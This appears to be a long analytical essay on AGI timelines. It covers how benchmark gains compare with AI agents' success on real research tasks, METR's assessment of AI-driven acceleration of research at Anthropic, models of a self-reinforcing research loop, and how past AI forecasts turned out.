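A separate audit covers who wrote the definition, who benefits from the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may change the rule. Huang and Brockman, whose companies sell the chips and the model respectively, both announced success themselves. Aguilera Briones stresses that an interest in the outcome does not make a claim false, but the expert panel in the 2025 Microsoft agreement would have been a better judge than Huang or Brockman.

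Aguilera Briones tested the framework on an invented claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of five kinds of definition, only the kind based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on levels of ability, psychological tests and learning efficiency did not support it, and the economic kind was inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing workers. A sixth position rejects yes-or-no answers. But Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and did all the scoring alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Nobody yet knows whether other judges would give the same ratings, or how Astra would do.

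The criteria are also designed for settling claims, but definitions have other uses. A government worried about dangerous AI might prefer a threshold that triggers too early over one that experts can apply perfectly but that triggers too late. A forecaster might prefer a measure with a long, steady trend, even if it would make a poor legal standard.

The two views of AGI are mostly compatible. Someone can think that AI improves gradually and unevenly, and that AGI has no exact date, but still expect the year AI research stops needing people to be one of the most important in history. The views disagree about whether AI will become able to do the last human tasks all at around the same time or one by one. If this happens within a few months, a single date will give people most of what they want from an AGI forecast. If it takes a decade, a forecast of "AGI by 2035" could be right for programming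 and ten years too early for management.

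## Whether benchmark gains carry over to real work

Forecasts of early AGI mostly extrapolate from tests, so they assume that AI is improving about as fast at real work. Two sets of figures from November 2026 put that assumption in doubt. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish test tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task AI can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* shows that in October the company's agents completed only 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

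### How tests differ from jobs

Unlike ordinary work, METR's tasks come with exact instructions and results that a computer can mark. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of other differences: none of the tasks involve working with or against other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small, biased sample of its staff's peers, and he concludes that the graph is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace office workers. That conclusion is too strong, because a model that can't do a simplified version of a job is unlikely to manage the real one, so rising scores are at least a necessary step toward replacing those workers.

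Lee adds that the goals of a workplace task may change partway through, and that people may disagree about whether the result is good. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* predicts that within five years language models will succeed at month-long tasks half the time, but only where there is a reliable way to check the result, which real software work often lacks.

Most jobs also require a success rate above 50%. ShellBench, a new test based on more than 10 million real interactions with AI agents, has agents run personal errands in a setting full of emails, receipts, outdated information and phishing attempts. According to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, GPT-6 Astra, the best model, succeeded in all three identical runs on fewer than half of the tasks. If the runs were independent, a model with a 79% chance of success on each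 run would succeed in all three about 49% of the time. In one task, agents overlooked that a child had to be collected from school 79.5% of the time.

A single time horizon also hides large differences between kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI*, written when the best 50% horizon was about an hour, discusses why AI had not yet taken over shorter tasks such as writing emails. One example is OSWorld, a test of simple computer use. People took a median of 112 seconds per task and succeeded about 73% of the time, while the best AI systems then succeeded little more than 40% of the time. Yet AI could already find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

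### Naam's comparison

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compares the forecasters' curves with data from inside two AI companies. In September 2026, OpenAI published its agents' monthly success rates from January to July on research tasks of different lengths. Google DeepMind released a similar chart for Gemini Argon, covering a single period. OpenAI extended its series and revised the method in its November report.

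Naam finds that success falls to 80% when tasks reach a length of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards because researchers may have given agents ambiguous or impossible tasks and because the agents' tools sometimes fail.

He then estimates the same models' 80% horizons on METR's tests, using the rule that this horizon doubles with every five-point increase on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Multiplying the real-work horizons by his published ratios gives the hours in this table.

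| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon on real work | 16 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 80% horizon the tests would suggest | about 9 hours | about 6 hours |
| Gap | 33 times | 41 times |

The original *AI 2027* forecast is further off. In its fast scenario, models would by now complete software tasks that take people months. Naam calculates that these tasks are more than 100 times as long as the real tasks models can complete.

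Naam's second finding matters more for AGI timelines. He says OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. OpenAI's published success rates for March and October allow a rough check. The last two rows below come from drawing METR's S-shaped curve through each month's two success rates, assuming the tasks are 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

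| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On these figures, the 50% horizon doubled in about five months, not much slower than on METR's tests. The 80% horizon grew at a rate that would take about 19 months to double it. Agents got much better at long tasks they used to fail, but the length of task they could complete reliably barely increased. On METR's tests, the two horizons have grown at similar rates. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's internal capabilities index has been rising by 16.4 points a year. By Naam's five-point rule, the 80% horizon should have almost quadrupled in seven months, though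 OpenAI's index uses a different mix of tests from Epoch AI's.

The check supports Naam, but it is fragile because it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than the two-hour ones it starts from. If agents had done worse on the longer tasks in October, completing only 30% instead of 35%, the curve would be steeper and the same method would give an 80% horizon of 36 minutes, more than double the horizon it gives now.

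Part of Naam's 33-fold gap may also come from how people estimate task length. METR's times are for skilled programmers in general, and a specialist in the field might be up to ten times faster. Naam acknowledges this but replies that the gap is much more than tenfold. But if OpenAI's estimates assume such specialists and the full factor of ten applies, the remaining gap is only about 3.3-fold, close to Redwood Research's two- or threefold estimate for AI companies' typical internal tasks.

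The growth rate is also hard to interpret because researchers choose which tasks to delegate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. The rate could also understate improvement, because researchers who trust their agents more may give them vaguer assignments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that agents rarely did any high-level planning in the period covered by OpenAI's first report. Success rates for delegated tasks are therefore weak evidence of how agents would perform on the work researchers keep for themselves.

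Even among delegated tasks, success rates vary widely. Agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor a training run but only 35% of assignments to launch one. They succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks, 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure, and 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar adds that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

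### Whether the gap is only a delay

Other sceptics soon took up Naam's analysis. Marcus praised Naam, and Hanania used Naam's chart in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* to answer a critic who had cited exponential growth on METR's tests and the ECI as evidence for very short timelines.

Todd had already described the most important counterargument. In its original study, METR rated how "messy" each task was and found that AI did worse on messier tasks but was improving at them about as fast as at less messy ones. If that is also true of real work, AI will reach each level later than tests suggest, but the delay won't grow. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at four months per doubling the delay would be about 20 months.

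How much a lag matters therefore depends on the growth rate. This table starts from Naam's 16 minutes at 80% success in October 2026.

| Doubling time on real work | A working week (40 hours) | A working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Early 2029 | Early 2031 |
| 7 months | End of 2030 | Spring 2034 |
| 12 months | Around the start of 2034 | 2039 |
| 19 months | Early 2038 | Early 2047 |

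When AI could reliably complete a year's research work depends on how quickly the length of the tasks it can handle doubles. If that length doubles every four months, AI will reach year-long tasks in less than five years. A doubling time of seven or twelve months puts the date five to fifteen years away, and 19 months puts it more than fifteen years away. A system that could do this work would not necessarily be AGI.

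The evidence for similar growth rates is mostly old. METR's messiness ratings come from its first study, before reinforcement learning made up much of training, and even the messiest tasks were much tidier than original research. Epoch AI warns that progress on tasks without a clear way to check the results may not have sped up since 2024 as it has in mathematics and programming. Progress on the two kinds of task could therefore have kept the same pace until 2024 and diverged afterwards.

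METR's November update, which Naam mentions as an attempt to close the gap between tests and work, reports mixed results. Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that require judgement, such as designing a new AI evaluation. Newsroom America reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and other recent models now reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. That is progress, but the models' work still falls short of a useful evaluation. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz, a co-author of the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

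### Studies of people at work

Field studies avoid artificial tasks by measuring people doing their own work. From February to June 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, randomly allowing or forbidding AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%), and the developers overestimated the benefit of AI by about 40 percentage points. Coding agents have improved greatly since then, so the trial is now mainly useful as a warning against relying on self-reports.

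METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. This time AI appeared to reduce working time by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals included zero, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

METR considers these results unreliable because developers had come to find AI too useful to work without. Some refused to take part if they had to do half their work without it, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. People who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken.

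Leaving out a few tasks that AI greatly speeds up can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer submits ten two-hour tasks on which AI saves 4% of the time, and holds back one 20-hour task that AI reduces to two hours. The trial would record a saving of 4%, but AI would have cut the developer's total time from 40 hours to about 21, a saving of 47%. METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound, though it can't say how far below the true effect they are.

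From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimate of how much AI increased the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. The gain in speed is larger than the gain in value when people use AI for extras they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an afternoon, although the project hardly needs one.

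Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier overestimates, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond.

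Counting what developers produce avoids relying on their own estimates. A study of 802 developers by He and colleagues found that the amount of work they merged into shared projects about doubled. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%. Amdahl's law would predict a difference like this if writing code had been about 36% of the work behind a release and the rest, such as planning, reviewing and testing, went no faster.

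### Revenue, adoption and earnings

People who expect AGI soon can point to the leading AI companies' revenue, which is about $100 billion a year and growing fast. Customers would be unlikely to pay that much for tools that didn't help them, so the revenue is strong evidence that AI does a lot of useful work. But it doesn't show how much AI can do alone. An engineer who gives an agent 20 short tasks a day and checks each one may be a very profitable customer, even if the agent can't be trusted with a longer task.

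Revenue is also risky to extrapolate. Marcus criticises a forecast that Anthropic will earn $2 trillion in 2030 as an example of what he calls the "trillion pound baby fallacy", the mistake of assuming that a baby who doubles its weight in four months will keep doing so until adulthood.

The effect on customers' profits is less impressive so far. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 37% of companies reported that AI had affected their earnings at all, the same share as a year earlier. Meanwhile, among companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, the share expanding their use of agents rose from 27% to 40%. If agents could already take over whole jobs cheaply, more companies would probably report an effect on their earnings.

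One explanation for the flat earnings is the slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. This is more plausible if companies don't yet trust agents to work alone, as the title of *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* suggests. Flat earnings are therefore equally compatible with very capable AI and with AI that needs constant checking, so they don't help much in choosing between the two.

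Slow adoption is a much weaker explanation for OpenAI's success rates. Its researchers use the company's newest models, and two thirds of the researchers run four or more agents at once at peak times, according to Infobae. Their agents still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October. OpenAI's figures are therefore the best available evidence that real work is harder for AI than tests suggest, although they cover only one company and one kind of work.

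### What data would settle it

The most useful evidence would be success rates on real assignments, published monthly by several companies. The shortest forecasts rely on Anthropic's progress, and Naam criticises the company for not publishing data as detailed as OpenAI's.

Companies could also keep a sample of old assignments and give the same ones to each new model, which would separate improvements in AI from changes in what people delegate to it. People familiar with the project should estimate or measure how long each task takes and judge whether the result is good enough to use. For studies of productivity, METR suggests randomising developers instead of tasks, so that each person does all their work either with AI or without it. That would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but it would make recruiting them even harder.

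The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* describes a way to compare AI with people on cost. METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The AI achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where human contributors spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Of six AI models, the best had an expenditure horizon of about $3,300, and two made no real progress. A computer can easily check the contest's results, so the difficulty seems to lie in finding new improvements once the obvious ones are gone. METR stresses that its estimate of the human cost is very uncertain, and newer models may do better.

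OpenAI's own series could narrow the dispute within a year. Starting from Naam's 16 minutes, its 80% horizon will pass two hours by October 2027 if it doubles every four months, but will reach only about 25 minutes by then if it doubles every 19 months.

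## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

AI can speed up research without being able to do it alone. A researcher whose agents fail half their assignments may still get far more done if she can hand out assignments quickly and spot failures easily. AI could therefore be greatly speeding up research despite OpenAI's mixed success rates. METR tried to measure this effect at Anthropic, and its estimate is the main reason the AI Futures Project brought its dates forward to 2027.

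### What METR measured

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on work with the company from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, records of how much code people had written, and internal surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

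The main result is a ratio. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called the AECI. According to an online summary, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits two straight lines to the scores, one before a break and one after it, and compares their slopes:

acceleration = slope after the break / slope before the break

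METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

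Either slope could be misleading. The later one is an average over the year, so it doesn't show whether progress was still accelerating in October or had jumped to a faster pace and stayed there. METR did see signs that some growth rates had risen further. The earlier slope may be too low a baseline, because METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Suppose Anthropic's score rose by 10 points a year before the break and 19 after it, but a company with its resources would normally have gained 13. Progress would then have sped up by a factor of about 1.5 relative to the normal pace, and the rest of the measured 1.9 would be Anthropic catching up.

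The AECI also consists mostly of tasks with easily checked answers, where AI has improved fastest. METR cites this as a reason it may have overestimated the acceleration. But METR also found that the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects, which would make the estimate too low.

Much of the evidence for acceleration comes from models that nobody outside Anthropic can use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which Anthropic finished training between July and October. Zvi accepts that people who looked only at public models could reasonably see one jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise no change of pace. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the unreleased models are also why METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic gave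 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5. If Anthropic releases them, outsiders can test for themselves whether the steeper trend holds.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR stresses that its estimate that AI accounts for 80% of the current acceleration is very uncertain. It is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not start growing faster, but better training methods, stronger staff or more computing power for experiments could also have contributed. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since, so the 80% figure applies to October 2026, not to the whole year's gains.

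METR's team had not expected a large acceleration. Better algorithms get harder to find, and progress also depends on training compute, so doubling the pace would take a remarkable increase in the other inputs. Zvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI progress, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Because METR's result surprised its own team, they are less likely to have simply found what they were looking for. However, NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that METR's staff still disagreed about the evidence.

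Estimates of how much AI speeds up the researchers themselves (their labour uplift) provide more direct evidence. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff reported a 12-fold uplift from the company's best internal model. According to The Indian Express, this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5.

METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and making one person faster does not speed up a whole company by the same factor. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's surveys in May, when the company cited one as evidence that AI was far from automating research. It objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Similar polls are also poor evidence for a 12-fold uplift now.

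Thomas Kwa, lead author of METR's original time-horizon study, tried to avoid self-reports by using code instead. Anthropic had said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. A simple version of the argument assumes that research needs coding and other work equally, and that more of one can partly make up for less of the other:

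research output ∝ √(code × other work)

Eight times as much code, with the same amount of other work, then gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. If coding counts for only a third, output doubles, because the cube root of eight is two.

These figures assume that a line of code is as useful as it used to be, which is doubtful if AI writes longer programs or code that people would once have considered unnecessary. A commenter on Kwa's post also points out that if other work were a strict bottleneck and coding had taken half of a researcher's time, the amount of useful code could at most double, even if coding now took no time. If the amount of code rose eightfold, much of it would then be surplus, perhaps written to test ideas that rarely worked out. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

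*My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post from earlier in the year, gives much lower estimates, though only for research engineering. These estimates are mostly for less capable models, so they don't directly contradict the later ones.

| Estimate | Period | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|
| *My picture of the present in AI*, engineering only | Start of 2026 | About 1.4 |
| *My picture of the present in AI*, engineering only | Shortly before the Mythos announcement | About 1.6 |
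| Kwa, from merged code | April to June 2026 | More than 2 |
| Anthropic staff using Claude Mythos 5 | A few months before the October polls | About 6 |
| Anthropic staff using the best internal model | October 2026 | About 12 |
| Cotra, worked back from METR's result | October 2026 | About 10 |

### Assistance and autonomy

Anthropic's own automation index uses a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. One step below full autonomy, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. It did at least large parts of the work, under close direction, in more than 90% of cases, and it was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

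Suppose the work Claude led took no human time, and the index measures shares of the time people would once have spent. A tenfold labour uplift would then require people to do the other 74% of the work in 10% of the original total time, or 7.4 times as fast. That is a lot to expect for tasks where a person still directs AI closely. Claude may have led more of the work by October. If it led half, people would have to do the rest five times as fast, which is more plausible but still a large gain.

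The failures of OpenAI's agents on research tasks, and of the models METR asked to design evaluations, also suggest that people are still needed. Anthropic employees told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly as an assistant, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's summary of METR's view, that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own".

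If AI has doubled the pace of AI research while people still make the key decisions, automating those decisions could speed it up much more. But the decisions may be hard to automate because AI is weakest at the judgement they require.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

The tenfold figure in the table is Cotra's, and it depends heavily on her assumption that labour and experiments matter about equally for discovering better algorithms. A more general version of her calculation shows how much. If AI makes overall progress *a* times as fast, computation grows at rate *c* and algorithms used to improve at rate *m*, then algorithms must now improve *k* times as fast, where

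k = a + (a − 1) × c/m

If doubling labour multiplies the rate of discovery by 2 to the power α, the labour uplift required is

U = k^(1/α)

Cotra's assumption corresponds to α = ½. The next table also includes α = ⅔, which makes labour more important, and α = ⅓, which makes experiments more important. It assumes that computation and algorithms used to contribute equally, so *c*/*m* is 1.

| How much AI speeds up overall progress | Algorithms must improve | Uplift if α = ⅔ | Uplift if α = ½ | Uplift if α = ⅓ |
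|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times as fast | 2 | 2.6 | 4 |
| 1.7 times | 2.4 times as fast | 3.7 | 5.8 | 14 |
| 2 times | 3 times as fast | 5.2 | 9 | 27 |
| 3 times | 5 times as fast | 11 | 25 | 125 |

The second row corresponds to METR's central guesses, a doubling with about 80% of it due to AI. The uplift ranges from less than four to 14 in that row alone, and from two, which is close to Kwa's estimate, to an implausible 125 across the whole table. Cotra's result is close to what Anthropic's staff reported, but other reasonable assumptions could have produced a very different result, so the match only weakly supports either figure.

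Cotra's estimate of ten includes an allowance for ideas getting harder to find. For example, suppose that algorithmic efficiency used to grow threefold a year and that each doubling makes the next about 1.4 times as hard. Improvements then became about 1.7 times as hard to find each year, and growth in staff and chips was just enough to compensate.

If algorithms now improve 2.5 times as fast, efficiency grows about 16-fold a year (3^2.5) and the difficulty rises about fourfold. Growth in staff and chips still covers only a factor of 1.7, so AI has to make up the remaining factor of about 2.3. Discovery rises only with the square root of labour, so labour uplift must grow roughly fivefold (2.3²) each year to maintain the faster pace. The uplift needed at first is 6.25 (2.5²), and it would have to reach ten within three or four months.

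If AI is the main reason for the faster pace, researchers' uplift from AI should be rising quickly. Self-reported uplift has doubled since the spring or summer, which fits, although the polls are too unreliable to prove much. If uplift stopped growing, progress should gradually fall back towards its old rate.

### When the loop grows and when it fades

AI can speed up AI research without causing runaway progress, because each improvement gives researchers more help but also uses up one of the easier discoveries. Economists model which effect is stronger, and METR's Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham wrote about one such model in July.

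The simplest case assumes that AI does all the research labour and that the number of chips is fixed. Doubling algorithmic efficiency then allows the same chips to do twice as much research labour. By Cotra's square-root rule, this makes discovery about 1.41 times as fast. If the next doubling of efficiency takes *d* times as much research as the last one, then

time for the next doubling = time for the last one × d / 1.41

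When *d* is below 1.41, each doubling comes sooner than the one before, and the loop grows. When *d* is above 1.41, each doubling takes longer, and the loop fades. Here is what happens if the first doubling takes four months:

| How much harder each doubling is than the last | The tenth doubling takes | All ten take |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | Less than 1 month | 21 months |
| 1.41 times | 4 months | 40 months |
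| 1.6 times | 12 months | 74 months |

Nobody knows *d* accurately enough to say which row is closest to the truth. In the first row, the formula implies infinitely many doublings within about 26 months, so it must break down at some point, for example when algorithms approach the best that chips can physically run. In the last row, progress would continue but slow down. Unlike in the example, companies keep adding chips, so if the loop faded, progress would probably return to the pace that the supply of chips allows rather than stop.

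The break-even value also depends on how better algorithms affect research. If they reduce the compute that experiments need and also increase AI labour, both inputs could double together, and the loop would grow as long as *d* was below 2. Better models may also improve the choice of experiments, which would raise the break-even value further. But if people still do some of the work, doubling efficiency less than doubles labour. If it raised labour by only 50%, the break-even value would be the square root of 1.5, or about 1.22.

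A doubled pace at Anthropic is therefore compatible with either outcome, because researchers become more productive when they first start using capable AI, even if the loop will later fade. To distinguish the two, we would need to know whether each new generation of AI speeds up research more than the last did, after allowing for extra chips and staff. METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months in algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it is not confident in this conclusion. According to Zvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion, so outsiders cannot tell whether METR tested for the kind of fading shown in the last row.

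### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra describes two conditions in the version in force since July 2026. Overall capabilities must be improving, or Anthropic must expect them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the cause is automation of research rather than faster growth in computation or other inputs.

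Anthropic said in its stock-market listing documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Based on METR's assessment and the policy, Cotra thinks Anthropic already has. METR was more cautious in a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It considered it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

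The first condition compares progress with the fastest earlier rate, so a company cannot meet it just by recovering from a slow period. METR's comparison starts in March 2024 and may include a slow period. If Anthropic earlier sustained a rate above its recent average, progress at 1.9 times that average would fall further short of a doubling. Whether the second condition is met depends on how strictly one reads it. METR's central guess of about 1.7 is too low if AI alone must double the pace, but Cotra's reading is reasonable if AI only has to be the main cause of an overall doubling.

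The company was also less forthcoming in public than in private. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in August Anthropic publicly described its research as significantly faster because of AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, he says, put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. According to METR, quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

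### What outsiders can check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose only that information had been removed and whether its conclusions depended on it. It said they did. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that revealing what drives the speed-up would help competitors go faster and so increase the risks METR is worried about.

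His reason is sensible, but everyone else has to rely on METR's judgement. METR, which saw the full evidence, says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to combine it. The two Anthropic employees who worked most closely with METR also collected data and did some of the analysis. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models. This doesn't suggest that METR's result is wrong, but an independent team with the same data might have chosen a different baseline or given AI less credit.

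Anthropic had reasons both to exaggerate the speedup and to play it down. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its technology is improving faster. But its chief executive had also called for the industry to slow down, and news of a dramatic acceleration makes it harder to explain why the company does not slow down first.

McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stands against its policy. The most useful additions would be the acceleration measured against several baselines and separate figures for experiment compute, staff and AI's contribution. Similar data from other companies would show whether Anthropic is unusual. OpenAI's November figures on how well its models predict text help, but they show how fast the models are improving in pretraining, not how much of that improvement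 is due to AI.

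## How earlier forecasts turned out

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI for 2035, but people have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of their deadlines have passed. Forecasters have also predicted test scores, revenue and economic effects for 2025 and 2026. Comparing those predictions with the results gives a better idea of how wrong forecasters tend to be and in which direction.

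### The first predictions

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do." Writers often date this prediction to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who read many early predictions in their original context, dates it to 1960. The prediction failed whichever date is right. Simon's claim was narrower than it sounds, because he expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face.

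In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Minsky denied having said it, and the article carelessly called Alan Turing "Ronald". Better evidence of early optimism comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who guessed in 1962 that machines able to design better machines would set off an explosion in science in 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years.

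Many of their colleagues were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines to reach adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% after more than 50 years. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that the median answer of 50 years was longer than the median in almost all later surveys. Those 50 years ended in 2022, so roughly three fifths of the respondents were too optimistic.

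*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 95 predictions of when AI would arrive, to test an old joke that it is always 15 to 25 years away. About a third of the predictions classed as expert put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did a slightly larger share of the rest. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts predicted no better than anyone else.

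The conclusion that experts and non-experts make similar predictions came from a spreadsheet error, as AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains. The comparison used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, so people such as Ray Kurzweil appeared in both groups. Armstrong re-sorted the data and found that 54% of predictions by AGI researchers put AGI 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people outside AI and futurism. The groups may differ mainly because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it.

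Armstrong and Sotala's theoretical argument, which does not depend on the spreadsheet, is that experts judge best when they quickly learn whether they were right, and someone who predicts AI in 20 years gets no such feedback. Forecasts for the next year or two don't have this problem.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with what different groups had expected. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts had underestimated it less, while company heads had slightly overestimated it. What company heads expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

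The table shows some of the forecasts behind this ranking, plus the time-horizon medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro has competitive programming problems.

| What they forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd 32%, higher than most | 94% by September 2026 |
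| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd 23%, well above average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Effect on GDP and employment by now | Not large | Not large |

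The groups do not rank in the same order on every question, since superforecasters gave the highest median of the three for the time horizon. Most forecasters underestimated the technology but correctly expected the economy to carry on much as before (last row).

Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and he had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so a finding that most people were too sceptical supports his own view. However, he reports his own failures plainly, including a forecast that AI had only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027.

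The timing of Todd's review also exaggerates how often people underestimated progress. A forecast for the end of 2026 can be proven too low by July, but it can't be proven too high until 31 December. Todd's own median forecast, that the leading companies' revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of the year, may turn out to be too high.

He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he did not know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought about test scores in percentage points, although scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, on which going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Log-odds put such steps on an even scale:

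log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

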